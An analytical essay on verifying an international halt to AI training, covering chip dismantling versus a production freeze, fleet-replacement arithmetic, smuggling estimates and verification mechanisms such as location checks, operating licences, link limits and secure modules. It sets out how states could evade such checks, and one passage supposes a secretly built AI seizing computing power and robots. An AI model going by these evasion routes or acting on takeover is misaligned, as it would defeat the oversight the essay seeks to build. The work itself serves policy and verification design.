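Countries have destroyed expensive equipment under treaties before. Scher and colleagues mention that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Countries have declared 97 chemical weapons plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention and have verifiably destroyed most of them. But warships and chemical weapons don't earn money for investors. A closer comparison is the Montreal Protocol, after which Congress banned chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers could sell substitutes for those chemicals, but there is no obvious substitute for an AI chip.

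### Hidden projects when chips are scarce

One of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling the supply chain was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but raised a problem with hidden projects. Suppose a country secretly kept 100,000 GPUs. Under Plan A, the legal data centers would be so much larger that the hidden GPUs would give the country little strategic advantage. If governments had destroyed most of the world's other chips, the same GPUs might give it a large one.

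In a scenario the author imagines, the economy has recovered from the dismantling by 2040, but countries still can't agree on how to restart AI development safely. Meanwhile, a secret project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030. It is a few years away from fully automating AI research, and superintelligence might follow within a few more years. The author doesn't claim to know whether this would happen, and doesn't think it is obvious what result the AI Futures Project's models of AI progress and secret projects would give.

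This seems at odds with the argument by Scher and colleagues that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total, but the two arguments are about different dangers. If the fear is that someone will build an AI that nobody can control, 100,000 hidden chips are equally dangerous however many legal ones exist. But the number of chips other countries have matters a great deal if the fear is that one country will gain power over them.

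The commenter gave several reasons to worry less about secret projects. If the United States and China had the political will to blow up their own EUV machines, both governments would probably be too afraid of AI to attempt a secret project, and the commenter couldn't see who else could hide 100,000 GPUs. Espionage would have a better than 70 percent chance of uncovering a secret project, and other countries would then very likely bomb it. GPUs also tend to break after about five years of use, and the project couldn't replace them.

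GPUs wear out, which weakens the author's example. A project that began with 100,000 GPUs in 2030 would have few of them still working in 2040, unless it had kept spares in storage. The same would be true under continued production if inspectors could track every new chip, so a freeze has the advantage only if some chips would otherwise go untracked.

The claim about espionage also has some support. If inspectors can find sites with 10,000 chips, as Scher and colleagues think they probably can, a country hiding 100,000 would need to split them among more than ten sites, which would slow training. However, 100,000 is far below the 1.5 million H100-equivalents mentioned in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. A government that expected shortages would also have a stronger reason to hoard chips before the dismantling began.

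The commenter also thinks Plan A would be more vulnerable to a secret project. Under Plan A, the world would be full of data centers, robots and drones. A smart AI developed in secret could seize a few percent of the world's computing power and connect itself to the robots. In a world with few chips and robots, the AI would first have to build an industry, and other countries would probably notice.

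Another participant rejected the idea that fear of AI would prevent cheating. In simple two-player models, the United States and China can each gain power by building AI slightly more capable than would be best for them jointly. If they thought AI was more dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit but still be tempted to exceed it. The original commenter replied that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by cheating. That may be true, but it is a weaker reason than fear of AI because it relies on honor rather than self-interest.

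The worry about hidden projects applies more to dismantling than to a freeze. If governments froze production but kept the existing chips at monitored sites, those chips would still vastly outnumber 100,000 hidden ones, and other countries could use them if they discovered a secret project. Governments would give up this protection if they chose dismantling for its long delay.

### How long the halt would have to last

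*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* expresses sympathy for Plan S, the full shutdown, but doesn't recommend it, arguing that such an agreement would be unstable over time and hard to get people to support. It therefore favors letting the public share in the gains from AI as it improves.

The commenter who proposed dismantling thinks the instability is a reason to destroy the factories. If the agreement collapsed, countries would have 10 to 20 years to revive it. The world might also improve in the meantime. The commenter finds it fairly plausible that over the next hundred years the world will make as much progress toward peace and democracy as Europe has since 1926. If the great powers were then as friendly as France and Germany are now, restarting AI development would be safer. The commenter admits the proposal is less promising if this trend fails or the agreement breaks down very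 early.

Another participant agreed that dismantling would be better than nothing, but thought it would waste the time it gained. Under Plan A, people could use increasingly capable AI for useful work, including research on how to make AI safe. Whether giving this up is a loss depends on how much one trusts that research. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks that people who work with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he believes has a chance of succeeding.

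One participant prefers either a long shutdown or "Plan A*", which would keep Plan A's agreement between governments but replace its data-center boom with heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power. Algorithms would still improve, but much more slowly, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. The participant thinks that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years, but gives no calculation. The estimate depends on how much research needs large numbers of chips. Another participant says about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gives no source. If the true share is much lower, tight limits on chips would gain less time. The plan would at least avoid a hardware overhang, which Forethought worries about under Plan A.

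MIRI's researchers propose a production ban only as a fallback, which avoids the cost of a freeze if monitoring works. Under their draft agreement, a plant that closed permanently under official oversight would no longer need inspection.

It would be hard to decide when monitoring has failed. Smuggling is meant to go undetected, and both governments would have reasons to give the system more time. Krueger warns that dismantling becomes less effective the longer governments wait, because more chips exist and openly released models keep getting more powerful. If a ban came after three years of production, governments would have three more years' worth of chips to find.

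## How quickly replacement would bring the chip fleet under control

The case for continued production assumes that new chips with verification features will replace ordinary chips. How quickly this happens depends on how many ordinary chips exist when the halt begins, how long they last and how fast factories can make replacements. Researchers have estimated all three, but their estimates of chip lifetimes are weak.

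### The stock and its growth

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running then, and if they take six months, about 12 million. The other 4 to 8 million were in warehouses, in transit or waiting to be installed. Inspectors would have to account for these chips at the start of a halt, and chips are probably easier to divert before installation.

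The stock roughly tripled in 2025 and has probably grown a little more slowly since. Quarterly sales of computing power have increased about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

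If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, companies sold about 13 million that year. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add about 33 million, so a halt that began on 1 January 2027 would probably start with a stock of about 53 million. This is a rough extrapolation.

Chip sales during the halt are harder to predict. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing fast. A halt would also remove training as a reason to buy chips. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Sales might well stop growing, so it makes sense to consider constant output as well as continued growth.

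### How long chips last

Owners retire a chip when it breaks or no longer earns enough to justify the electricity. Accountants spread its cost over the years it is expected to make money, and investors argue about whether companies assume too many years. That dispute matters less for a halt, because an unprofitable chip sold by a cloud company can still train a model for a buyer who doesn't care about profit. Retiring a chip therefore reduces the danger only if the owner destroys it.

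Estimates of how long chips physically last tend to be around five years, including the one from the commenter who proposed dismantling the industry. *Supply Capacity Model*, an online model of the chip supply, assumes that chips go out of use steadily over five or six years.

Nvidia's older chips seem to have lasted longer than they would have under steady retirement. Its Ampere generation went on sale in 2020 and sold mostly in 2021 and 2022. If a fifth of each year's Ampere chips had gone out of use annually, about half of the generation's computing power would have been lost by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8 percent was. Epoch estimated available computing power rather than counting working machines, so its figure for the power that remained could be too high.

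Owners also have reason to keep old chips while computing power is scarce. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in 2026. A training halt could reverse this increase by freeing chips for other work, and owners might then scrap their oldest and least efficient chips. Five years is a reasonable assumption for a chip's working life, but a longer life is possible and would slow replacement.

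### Diluting old chips without removing them

The share of governable chips can rise very fast even if every ordinary chip keeps running. Suppose the stock grows by a factor of g each year, every new chip is governable and no old chip retires. After t years, ordinary chips make up 1/gᵗ of the stock, so the governable share is 1 − 1/gᵗ. If the stock triples every year, the governable share is 67 percent after one year, 89 percent after two and 96 percent after three.

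The amount of unverified computing power has not fallen, despite the rapid progress these percentages suggest. If the halt began with 53 million H100-equivalents of ordinary chips, two years of tripling would raise the total to about 480 million. The original 53 million would still be there, enough for more than 500 training runs of 100,000 chips each.

Something similar has already happened to Nvidia's Volta chips, which went on sale in 2017. Their share of the computing power of all Nvidia AI chips fell from 95 percent in the third quarter of 2020 to 2 percent at the end of 2024 because Nvidia sold so many newer chips. The total computing power of the Volta chips fell by only about a fifth over the same period, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

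Dilution would also be much slower if factory output stopped growing. At the estimated 2026 rate of 33 million H100-equivalents a year, governable chips would make up 38 percent of the stock after one year, 56 percent after two and 65 percent after three. To reach 89 percent in two years, the industry would have to keep tripling the world's computing power every year during the halt, which people worried about hardware overhang want to prevent.

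If most legal work runs on governable chips, officials can concentrate on the shrinking part of the industry that still uses ordinary ones, and a large order for ordinary chips looks more suspicious. But someone could still train a dangerous model on the ordinary chips that remain.

### How little ordinary wear would replace at first

It might seem that the old chips would soon wear out by themselves. But the fleet has been growing so fast that most of it is nearly new, as the estimates for the end of 2026 show:

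| Year of sale | Computing power (million H100-equivalents) | Share of the fleet | Five years old by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 2 | 3% | 2028 |
| 2024 | 5 | 9% | 2029 |
| 2025 | 13 | 25% | 2030 |
| 2026 | 33 | 63% | 2031 |

The 2026 figure comes from the extrapolation above, and the earlier ones follow from Epoch AI's growth estimates. If every chip lasts exactly five years, only about 7 million of the 53 million H100-equivalents, or one-eighth of the fleet, would retire in the first three years of the halt. A simpler model, in which the fleet tripled every year before the halt, gives about 11 percent. Most of the fleet would retire in the fourth and fifth years.

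How quickly the fleet would be replaced depends heavily on when chips fail. If chips retired evenly over five years, with a fifth of each year's production dropping out annually, about 70 percent of the fleet would be gone within three years. The Ampere estimates suggest that most chips last several years before they retire, so the share gone by then seems closer to one-eighth. Inspectors could check this early in a halt by comparing data centers' failure records with the number of chips certified as destroyed.

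Slower growth before the halt would make the fleet older and speed up replacement a little. If the stock had only doubled each year, about 23 percent would reach age five within three years. A government that relied on ordinary wear would therefore gain something from a late halt, but only because more chips would have accumulated first.

### Replacing every old chip with a new one

Factories could replace the fleet much faster if owners gave up an old chip for every new one. At 33 million H100-equivalents a year, factories would take about 19 months to match the 53 million in the fleet. If the fleet had tripled in the year before the halt, that year's output would equal 67 percent of the stock, and the exchange would take 18 months. Sales have been rising throughout the year, and at the rate of the last quarter of 2026 the exchange would take about 14 months.

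These times assume that each new unit of computing power displaces an equal amount of old computing power. Replacing chips one for one would give a different result. According to Epoch AI, the roughly 800,000 TPUs (AI chips made with Google) that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the power of 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 H100s each. If an owner gave up one H100 for each new TPU, the exchange would remove only 40 percent as much computing power as it added.

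Better chips would also speed up replacement, as measured by computing power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, projected that computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, with chips becoming 1.35 times better and the number produced rising 1.65-fold. If this is about right, a factory that makes the same number of chips each year still produces about a third more computing power each year.

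Installing the new chips would add some time. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware, and by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. Technicians would also have to remove the old chips, and inspectors would have to confirm that owners had destroyed them.

The larger problem is that owners would have to scrap chips that still worked well, since almost nine-tenths of the fleet would be less than two years old at the start of the halt. No owner would do this voluntarily while the chips could still earn money, so governments would have to require it or pay for it. Otherwise, companies would install the new chips alongside the old ones, and the number of older chips without verification features would fall only as they wore out.

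### The wait for governable chips

Replacement can't start until factories have governable chips to sell. Scher and colleagues expected development to take two to five years, so a two-year wait is optimistic for strong features, although simpler ones might arrive sooner.

If factories made ordinary chips for those two years at the 2026 rate, they would add about 67 million H100-equivalents. The ordinary stock would grow about 2.3-fold, from 53 million to about 120 million. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold each year instead, the stock would reach about 345 million.

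The delay also makes the exchange take longer, because there are more chips to replace. The following calculations assume that output stays at the 2026 rate, chips last five years, and owners give up their oldest chips first.

| What factories do before governable chips are ready | Ordinary stock when they are ready (million H100-equivalents) | End of a full exchange | End of ordinary chips if they only wear out |
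|---|---|---|---|
| No wait: governable chips are ready at once | 53 | 1.6 years into the halt | 5 years |
| Make ordinary chips for two years | 120 | 5.6 years | 7 years |
| Make no AI chips for two years | 53 | 3.6 years | 5 years |
| Make ordinary chips for five years | 167 | 10 years | 10 years |

Two years of ordinary production would delay the end of a full exchange by two years compared with leaving the factories idle. After five years of ordinary production, an exchange would no longer save any time. The whole fleet would have been made during the halt, and factories would need five years to replace it, as long as the chips would take to wear out.

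The table overstates the case for idling factories in some ways. It leaves out the months a stopped plant would take to return to full output and the useful work the extra chips would do. Most importantly, inspectors could track chips made during the wait from the plant to a monitored site, which would make them much less dangerous than untracked chips. But if governments want to rely on turnover for verification, they have good reason to limit production of ordinary chips until governable ones are ready.

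If a basic verification feature were ready in six months, factories would add only about 17 million H100-equivalents of ordinary chips in the meantime, and full replacement could be finished in about two and a half years. The case for continued production therefore depends on how soon each feature can ship and whether a feature that ships early is worth having.

### How many chips can go missing

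A larger stock also makes hidden chips harder to rule out. Governments might, for example, want to make sure that no secret project has more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, though no government has agreed on a safe amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4.

The share of chips that can go missing is the limit divided by the stock. With a stock of 20 million, inspectors could lose track of one chip in 200, or 0.5 percent. As the stock grows, they have to be more accurate:

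| World stock (million H100-equivalents) | Share that can go missing under a limit of 100,000 | Hidden computing power if 0.5% goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (end of 2025) | 0.5% | 100,000 |
| 53 (end of 2026, extrapolated) | 0.19% | 265,000 |
| 120 (after two more years at the 2026 rate) | 0.08% | 600,000 |
| 200 (Plan A's figure for the start of 2029) | 0.05% | 1 million |

The 0.5 percent in the last column is the Plan A team's median estimate of roughly how much of the world's computing power a competent secret project in China could divert. The team thinks an American project could probably divert a similar share, but has studied that case less closely. One branch of the Plan A scenario assumes a smaller project, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million, or 0.25 percent. One team member estimates a risk of around 20 percent that a secret project would overtake the legal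 ones or be on course to do so.

This differs from the 1.5 percent of existing chips that Astral Codex Ten says investigators would fail to trace. Some untraced chips would be broken, forgotten or scattered among small owners, and a government would have to find and gather the rest before it could use them. If it gathered every untraced chip, it would have about 800,000 H100-equivalents (1.5 percent of 53 million).

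Even 0.5 percent is a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that an American national project with 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. At the same rate, 265,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁷, roughly six times what Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4. A project that spread its chips among many small sites would be much less efficient, but it would have far longer than 100 days.

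Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that could safely go missing. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling about threefold each year, a limit of 100,000 missing chips would have to fall to about 33,000 after one year to offer the same protection. If chip production continued at the 2026 rate, the stock would grow by about 60 percent over that year, so the share that could safely go missing would fall almost fivefold. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt, but that share would still shrink.

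### Whether 0.5 percent is realistic

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls (90 percent confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median is 3.3 percent of a world stock of 20 million, more than six times the share that Plan A's team thinks a secret project could divert.

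The comparison is not entirely fair to Plan A, because the smugglers only had to get past American officials, and the Chinese government had no obligation to help catch them. Once smuggled chips reach a Chinese data center, they can run openly. Under Plan A, both governments would let inspectors in, and a hidden project would have to conceal its chips even while they were running.

But those chips could give a secret project a head start. Forty percent of them would amount to 265,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.5 percent of the 2026 stock. The Chinese government might be able to find many of them more easily than American investigators could, so the Americans would have to trust its declaration or find the chips themselves.

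Trade records can help investigators detect missing chips and estimate roughly how many there are, but the records don't show where the chips are now. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The United States could also hide a given amount of computing power more easily than China could. Since 2022, about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. To hide 0.5 percent of the world's computing power, China would have to divert about 5 percent of its own, while the United States would have to divert only about 0.7 percent. An American project of that size would be much harder to find among the legal data centers,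 so Chinese officials would have good reason to demand very accurate counts in the United States.

Inspectors could locate most chips through a few large owners. In late 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Independent researchers have also found many of the sites, and by September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 of them, with an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power. Governments could also use customer records and intelligence to find chips, but the last few percent would be the hardest to locate.

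Electricity use would also limit how much computing power a project could hide. OpenAI's data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to run about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, 265,000 H100-equivalents would need about 290 megawatts, roughly what 230,000 American homes use. A project could split this load among several sites, and newer chips would need less power for the same computing, so it could hide more over time.

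The effect of further production depends on how many of the new chips would go missing. If inspectors lost track of 0.5 percent of them, factories running at the 2026 rate would supply a secret project with about 167,000 H100-equivalents a year, and the project would pass a limit of 100,000 in about seven months. If inspectors in the plants cut the loss to 0.05 percent, the project would need about six years to reach the limit from new chips alone. American export controls have had far higher losses than that, but they never put foreign inspectors inside the plants.

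## Which checks need new chips and which work on installed ones

Replacing installed chips with new ones helps verification only when the installed chips can't support a check. If a software update could add the check to chips already in data centers, governments wouldn't need new chips for it. And if inspectors at a monitored site could learn the same thing without touching the chips, the check would add little.

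Two published sets of ratings help sort the options. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of MIRI (2024), rates how feasible each method is and how long it would take to develop, assuming that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari relied on published literature and took the more conservative view where sources disagreed. Both sets of ratings are judgments rather than test results, because few of the chip-based methods have working prototypes.

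| Check | What it does | Ansari's rating | Scher and Thiergart's feasibility and lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Times a chip's replies to estimate where it is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research | High, 2–4 years |
| Operating licences | Stop or slow a chip that lacks current permission | Near-term on existing security features; versions that resist a state need research | Medium, 2–5 years |
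| Metering | Counts a chip's arithmetic operations | Needs research | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Limits on links | Slow the flow of data between groups of chips | Near-term with outside equipment; speculative inside the chip | High, under 1 year with outside equipment |
| Secure modules (FlexHEG) | Watch and restrict a chip from a processor beside it | Needs research | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Site inspections | Count chips and watch them | Currently deployable | High, under 1 year |
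| Re-running declared work | Repeats samples of what a site says it computed | Needs research | Medium, 1–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart treat licences and meters as functions that a secure module could perform, so those rows share one estimate.

### Location verification

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Suppose a server in Singapore gets the reply after 6 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the round trip was at most 1,800 kilometers and the chip must be within 900 kilometers. Signals in optical fiber move at about two-thirds of that speed, so the real distance is probably under 600 kilometers. China's island province of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip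 can't be there or on the Chinese mainland.

An owner can delay the chip's reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. Servers in several directions would narrow down the chip's location. According to a study by Brass and Aarne that Ansari cites, a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

The method isn't very precise, because cables don't run in straight lines and computers take time to respond. Each unexplained tenth of a millisecond adds about 10 kilometers of uncertainty. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in a declared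 data center or a secret one across town.

The bigger problem for a training halt is that a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. A chip training a forbidden model can send the same reply as one answering customers' questions. Location doesn't show who is using the chip either, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, because a company can rent computing power in another country without importing any hardware. The check could still help inspectors notice missing chips. If every declared chip had to reply once a day, inspectors would have a reason to visit when one stopped replying.

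Software can already estimate the location of some installed chips. Nvidia described its Fleet Intelligence software as an optional service in December 2025 and released it generally in May 2026. It is free and runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The Hopper generation includes the H100, which went into data centers years before the software existed. Owners install a small Nvidia program on their servers, and it sends information about the chips to an online portal. The software estimates location from network delays, not GPS, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

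A government that owns the chips would be harder to check than an ordinary customer. If its engineers extracted a chip's secret key, another device in an approved location could answer the location check in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main weakness and think existing chips probably don't protect their keys well enough. They expect chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop, including time for rival governments to test them. New chips could make the location check more trustworthy, but inspectors who count the chips in a building already get a more precise answer without having to trust a key.

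### Operating licences and meters

An operating licence lets officials stop a chip instead of only monitoring it. According to Ansari, RAND researchers have described a version in which a GPU falls to 1 percent of its normal performance when its licence expires. They compare it to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features.

A licence by itself shows only that someone approved the chip's continued operation. But in one arrangement that Scher and Thiergart describe, a regulator would renew the licence only if samples of the chip's memory matched the work its owner had declared. The samples would provide the evidence about training, and the licence would give the owner a reason to supply them.

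O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that some mechanisms of this kind might need only new firmware or drivers, the low-level software that operates a chip. A licence could therefore reach many installed chips fairly quickly. It might hold against a company that wants to avoid paperwork, but it would be much weaker against a state. The H100's existing security features protect cloud customers from one another, but RAND's researchers found that they don't protect the GPU from someone with physical access.

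A licence that could resist attacks by a state would probably have to be built into the chip. In the embedded off-switch design, each security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a percent. Ansari thinks 40,000 looks like a tight limit, because protecting each block against an attacker with laboratory equipment takes extra circuitry. Nobody has made such a chip, so the amount of circuitry it would need is still a guess.

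Aarne and colleagues, whose estimate Ansari uses, expect leading chip companies to need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms like these. They then allow another four years for the chips to spread widely enough to be useful, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Making more ordinary chips would not shorten the development stage.

A meter counts the arithmetic operations a chip performs, which caps how much the chip could have contributed to a training run. If the totals were low for every chip in a data center, those chips couldn't have done a large run together. But a busy chip performs a huge number of operations whether or not it is training a model. At the rate Epoch AI assumed for its hypothetical national project, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in less than a day. That is the size of the largest training run the MIRI draft permits, and a company running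 a popular chatbot on those chips would exceed that number every day without training anything. A meter would need to be combined with other evidence about what the operations were for.

H100s already contain counters that track operations, data transfers and power use, which officials could read without replacing the chips. But engineers designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against a determined owner. They would suit a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative companies. A meter that a foreign government could trust needs either a new chip or a secure device next to the old one.

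### Limits on the links between chips

Limits on the links between chips come much closer to separating training from inference. At each training step, the chips share gradients, which are adjustments to the model's parameters. A small group of chips running a finished model can produce answers by itself and send out only text.

Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and only a slow connection to anything outside it. Training a large model across pods would need far more outside bandwidth than running one. A full set of gradients for a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Over an outside connection of 1 gigabyte per second, a figure from a US government request for comment, each exchange of gradients would take 33 minutes instead of seconds. A pod that wrote 100,000 words per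 second would need less than 1 megabyte per second, so officials could set the limit far lower. At 10 megabytes per second, one exchange would take about 56 hours.

Better training methods could undo much of this. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. One of these projects, INTELLECT-1, synchronized its computers only once every 38 minutes. Other researchers have claimed that large-scale training can work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which would cut the 56 hours back to 33 minutes. It isn't clear that such methods can produce models as good as the best ones, but officials would have to account for these methods when setting the limit.

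The limit also does not prevent training inside one pod. At Epoch AI's assumed rate, 128 H100s would take about 70 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, and 128 chips two and a half times as powerful would take four weeks. A pod could therefore reach the MIRI threshold within a few months, although a run as large as Grok 4's would take it years.

Regular memory wipes would make prohibited training harder. A training run has to keep its partly trained model from one day to the next, so if inspectors overwrote all of a pod's memory every night and reloaded only an approved model, the operator would have to send the partly trained model out first and then bring it back. At 10 megabytes per second, a model with 100 billion parameters would take five and a half hours each way, and anyone watching the connection would see the traffic. Inspectors could check a wipe by filling the memory with random data,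 which would leave no room to hide anything else, and then asking for all of it back. They would also have to make sure the building contained no undeclared storage.

Limits on data transfer don't require new AI chips. Technicians could impose them with networking equipment, while inspectors and cameras confirmed that nobody had changed the cables. Scher and Thiergart think this system could be ready in under a year and consider it one of the best options if governments need verification soon. Inspectors wouldn't need to read anyone's code. The limits would mainly hinder permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video. If the limits were built into the chips, inspectors wouldn't have to check cables, but Ansari calls built-in limits speculative.

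### Secure modules beside the chip

Researchers have also designed a programmable module that could do several of these jobs. They call the approach a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Its secure processor would sit next to an AI chip and monitor the instructions and data going in and out. An enclosure around both would erase the module's secret keys, or disable the chip, if someone broke in.

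A FlexHEG module could provide far more evidence about training than a location check or a meter. According to Ansari, it could record how much computation went into a model and which data the developer used, and it might help show that a chip had not done a particular computation. It could also encrypt the traffic between chips so that only approved groups of chips could work together. Because the module's processor is programmable, officials could change the rules later, for example if a limit on the size of training runs replaced a total halt.

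The module would still need a way to recognize training. On a single chip, training and inference both consist of basic arithmetic, and a state could disguise one as the other. Scher and Thiergart mention letting chips run only programs that an international authority has approved, such as inference with a particular model. That would be easier to enforce than a general rule against training, but every new use of AI would need the authority's approval.

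Installed chips could carry such a module if technicians had physical access to them for a while. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and mass production and fitting another year. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also think that devices which intercept the data passing between chips could be added to existing hardware, but they caution that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

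Retrofitting installed chips might take two to three years, compared with five and a half to eight years for mechanisms built into new chips. The secure processor can be simpler and slower than an AI chip, so manufacturers could produce it much faster. Governments could even halt all AI chip production while factories made millions of modules.

The estimates may be optimistic. The engineers who proposed FlexHEG modules are confident that some version would work, but they say early ones might have to compromise on security and strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how much a module would slow the chip down. If all of a chip's data had to pass through a second processor, the slowdown could be considerable.

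Ansari's analysis of attackers suggests that perfect protection may be unnecessary. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the security of a few chips, but defeating thousands one at a time would be implausibly expensive. Inspectors would need only enough protection to ensure that tampering left evidence. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture is a more serious danger because it would affect every module at once. Each government would have to worry about such flaws in hardware that the other had helped to make.

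A retrofit also works only on chips that officials have found, whereas inspectors at the factory could make sure that every chip left with a module attached.

### What inspectors could check at monitored sites

At monitored sites, inspectors could count chips, match their identification numbers to a register and install cameras to check that nobody moved or replaced the chips. Scher and Thiergart think that the counting could start within a year and that joint monitoring of everything entering and leaving a site could follow in under two. The AI Futures Project estimates that Plan A's site monitoring would take one to two years to prepare.

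Cameras show that the chips are present, but not what they are doing. Power and network measurements provide some evidence of that. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training from such measurements with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only where nobody was trying to hide the training. A state could try to disguise training by running it less efficiently. Scher and Thiergart think a slowdown of about 20 percent might be enough to make training resemble inference, and a government would gladly accept that slowdown.

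One proposal would make the measurements more reliable by having an inspector briefly read the code while the site did approved work, and record the chips' power use and network traffic. After that, inspectors would watch only the measurements and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. The site's owner would reveal its software a few times instead of continuously. Inspectors would still have to be confident that the code they were shown was the code running on the chips.

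Power use is also a poor way to detect small training runs. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, drew about 150 kilowatts on average, roughly as much as 120 American homes, which an electricity company would hardly notice. Power measurements are more useful at declared sites, where inspectors know how much the equipment should draw, than for finding hidden ones.

Re-running declared work provides stronger evidence. The site would keep a detailed log of its chips' work, including the data, the settings and saved copies of any model in training. Inspectors would repeat random samples in a data center that both sides trusted and check that the results matched. If a site declares 10,000 pieces of work and 100 are false, inspectors who repeat 500 have a better than 99 percent chance of picking at least one false piece. If only ten are false, the chance drops to about 40 percent, but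 those ten would hide only 0.1 percent of the site's computation.

The hard part is accounting for everything the chips did. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could claim to be repeating calculations while using the extra capacity for something else. The two governments would also need a data center that neither could use to steal the other's models. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of one to five years.

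Inspectors could skip much of this research if governments let them read the code. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that access can make up for immature technology. That seems right, but such access would expose some of the most valuable secrets a government or company has.

The six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe include whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need no new chips and could start almost immediately, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The chip-based and sensor-based layers will probably be possible to evade until researchers solve several open problems. However, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to each problem they identified, so they expect that governments can eventually build all six layers.

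### Switching off chips that inspectors can't check

MIRI's draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It*, doesn't depend on any one of these methods. Article VII, on how owners use their chips, gives an international agency continuous access to declared sites. The agency could send inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and re-run computations. It could also use on-chip mechanisms, including retrofits.

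This article also requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors must keep confirming that the chips stay off. The agency may also allow chips to run with restrictions. It could slow the connections between them or limit how fast they calculate. It could also restrict the precision of their arithmetic, because AI work usually uses less precise numbers than scientific simulations do.

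The shutdown rule would let a halt begin before the better checks were ready. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could verify a shutdown in under a year, since a data center without electricity can't train anything. A long shutdown would be very expensive, though, because some of the chips might be running hospital software or other important services. It would also be hard to switch off only the AI chips in a building with other computers. Owners would have a strong incentive to accept retrofits, since chips that inspectors could check would be allowed to run.

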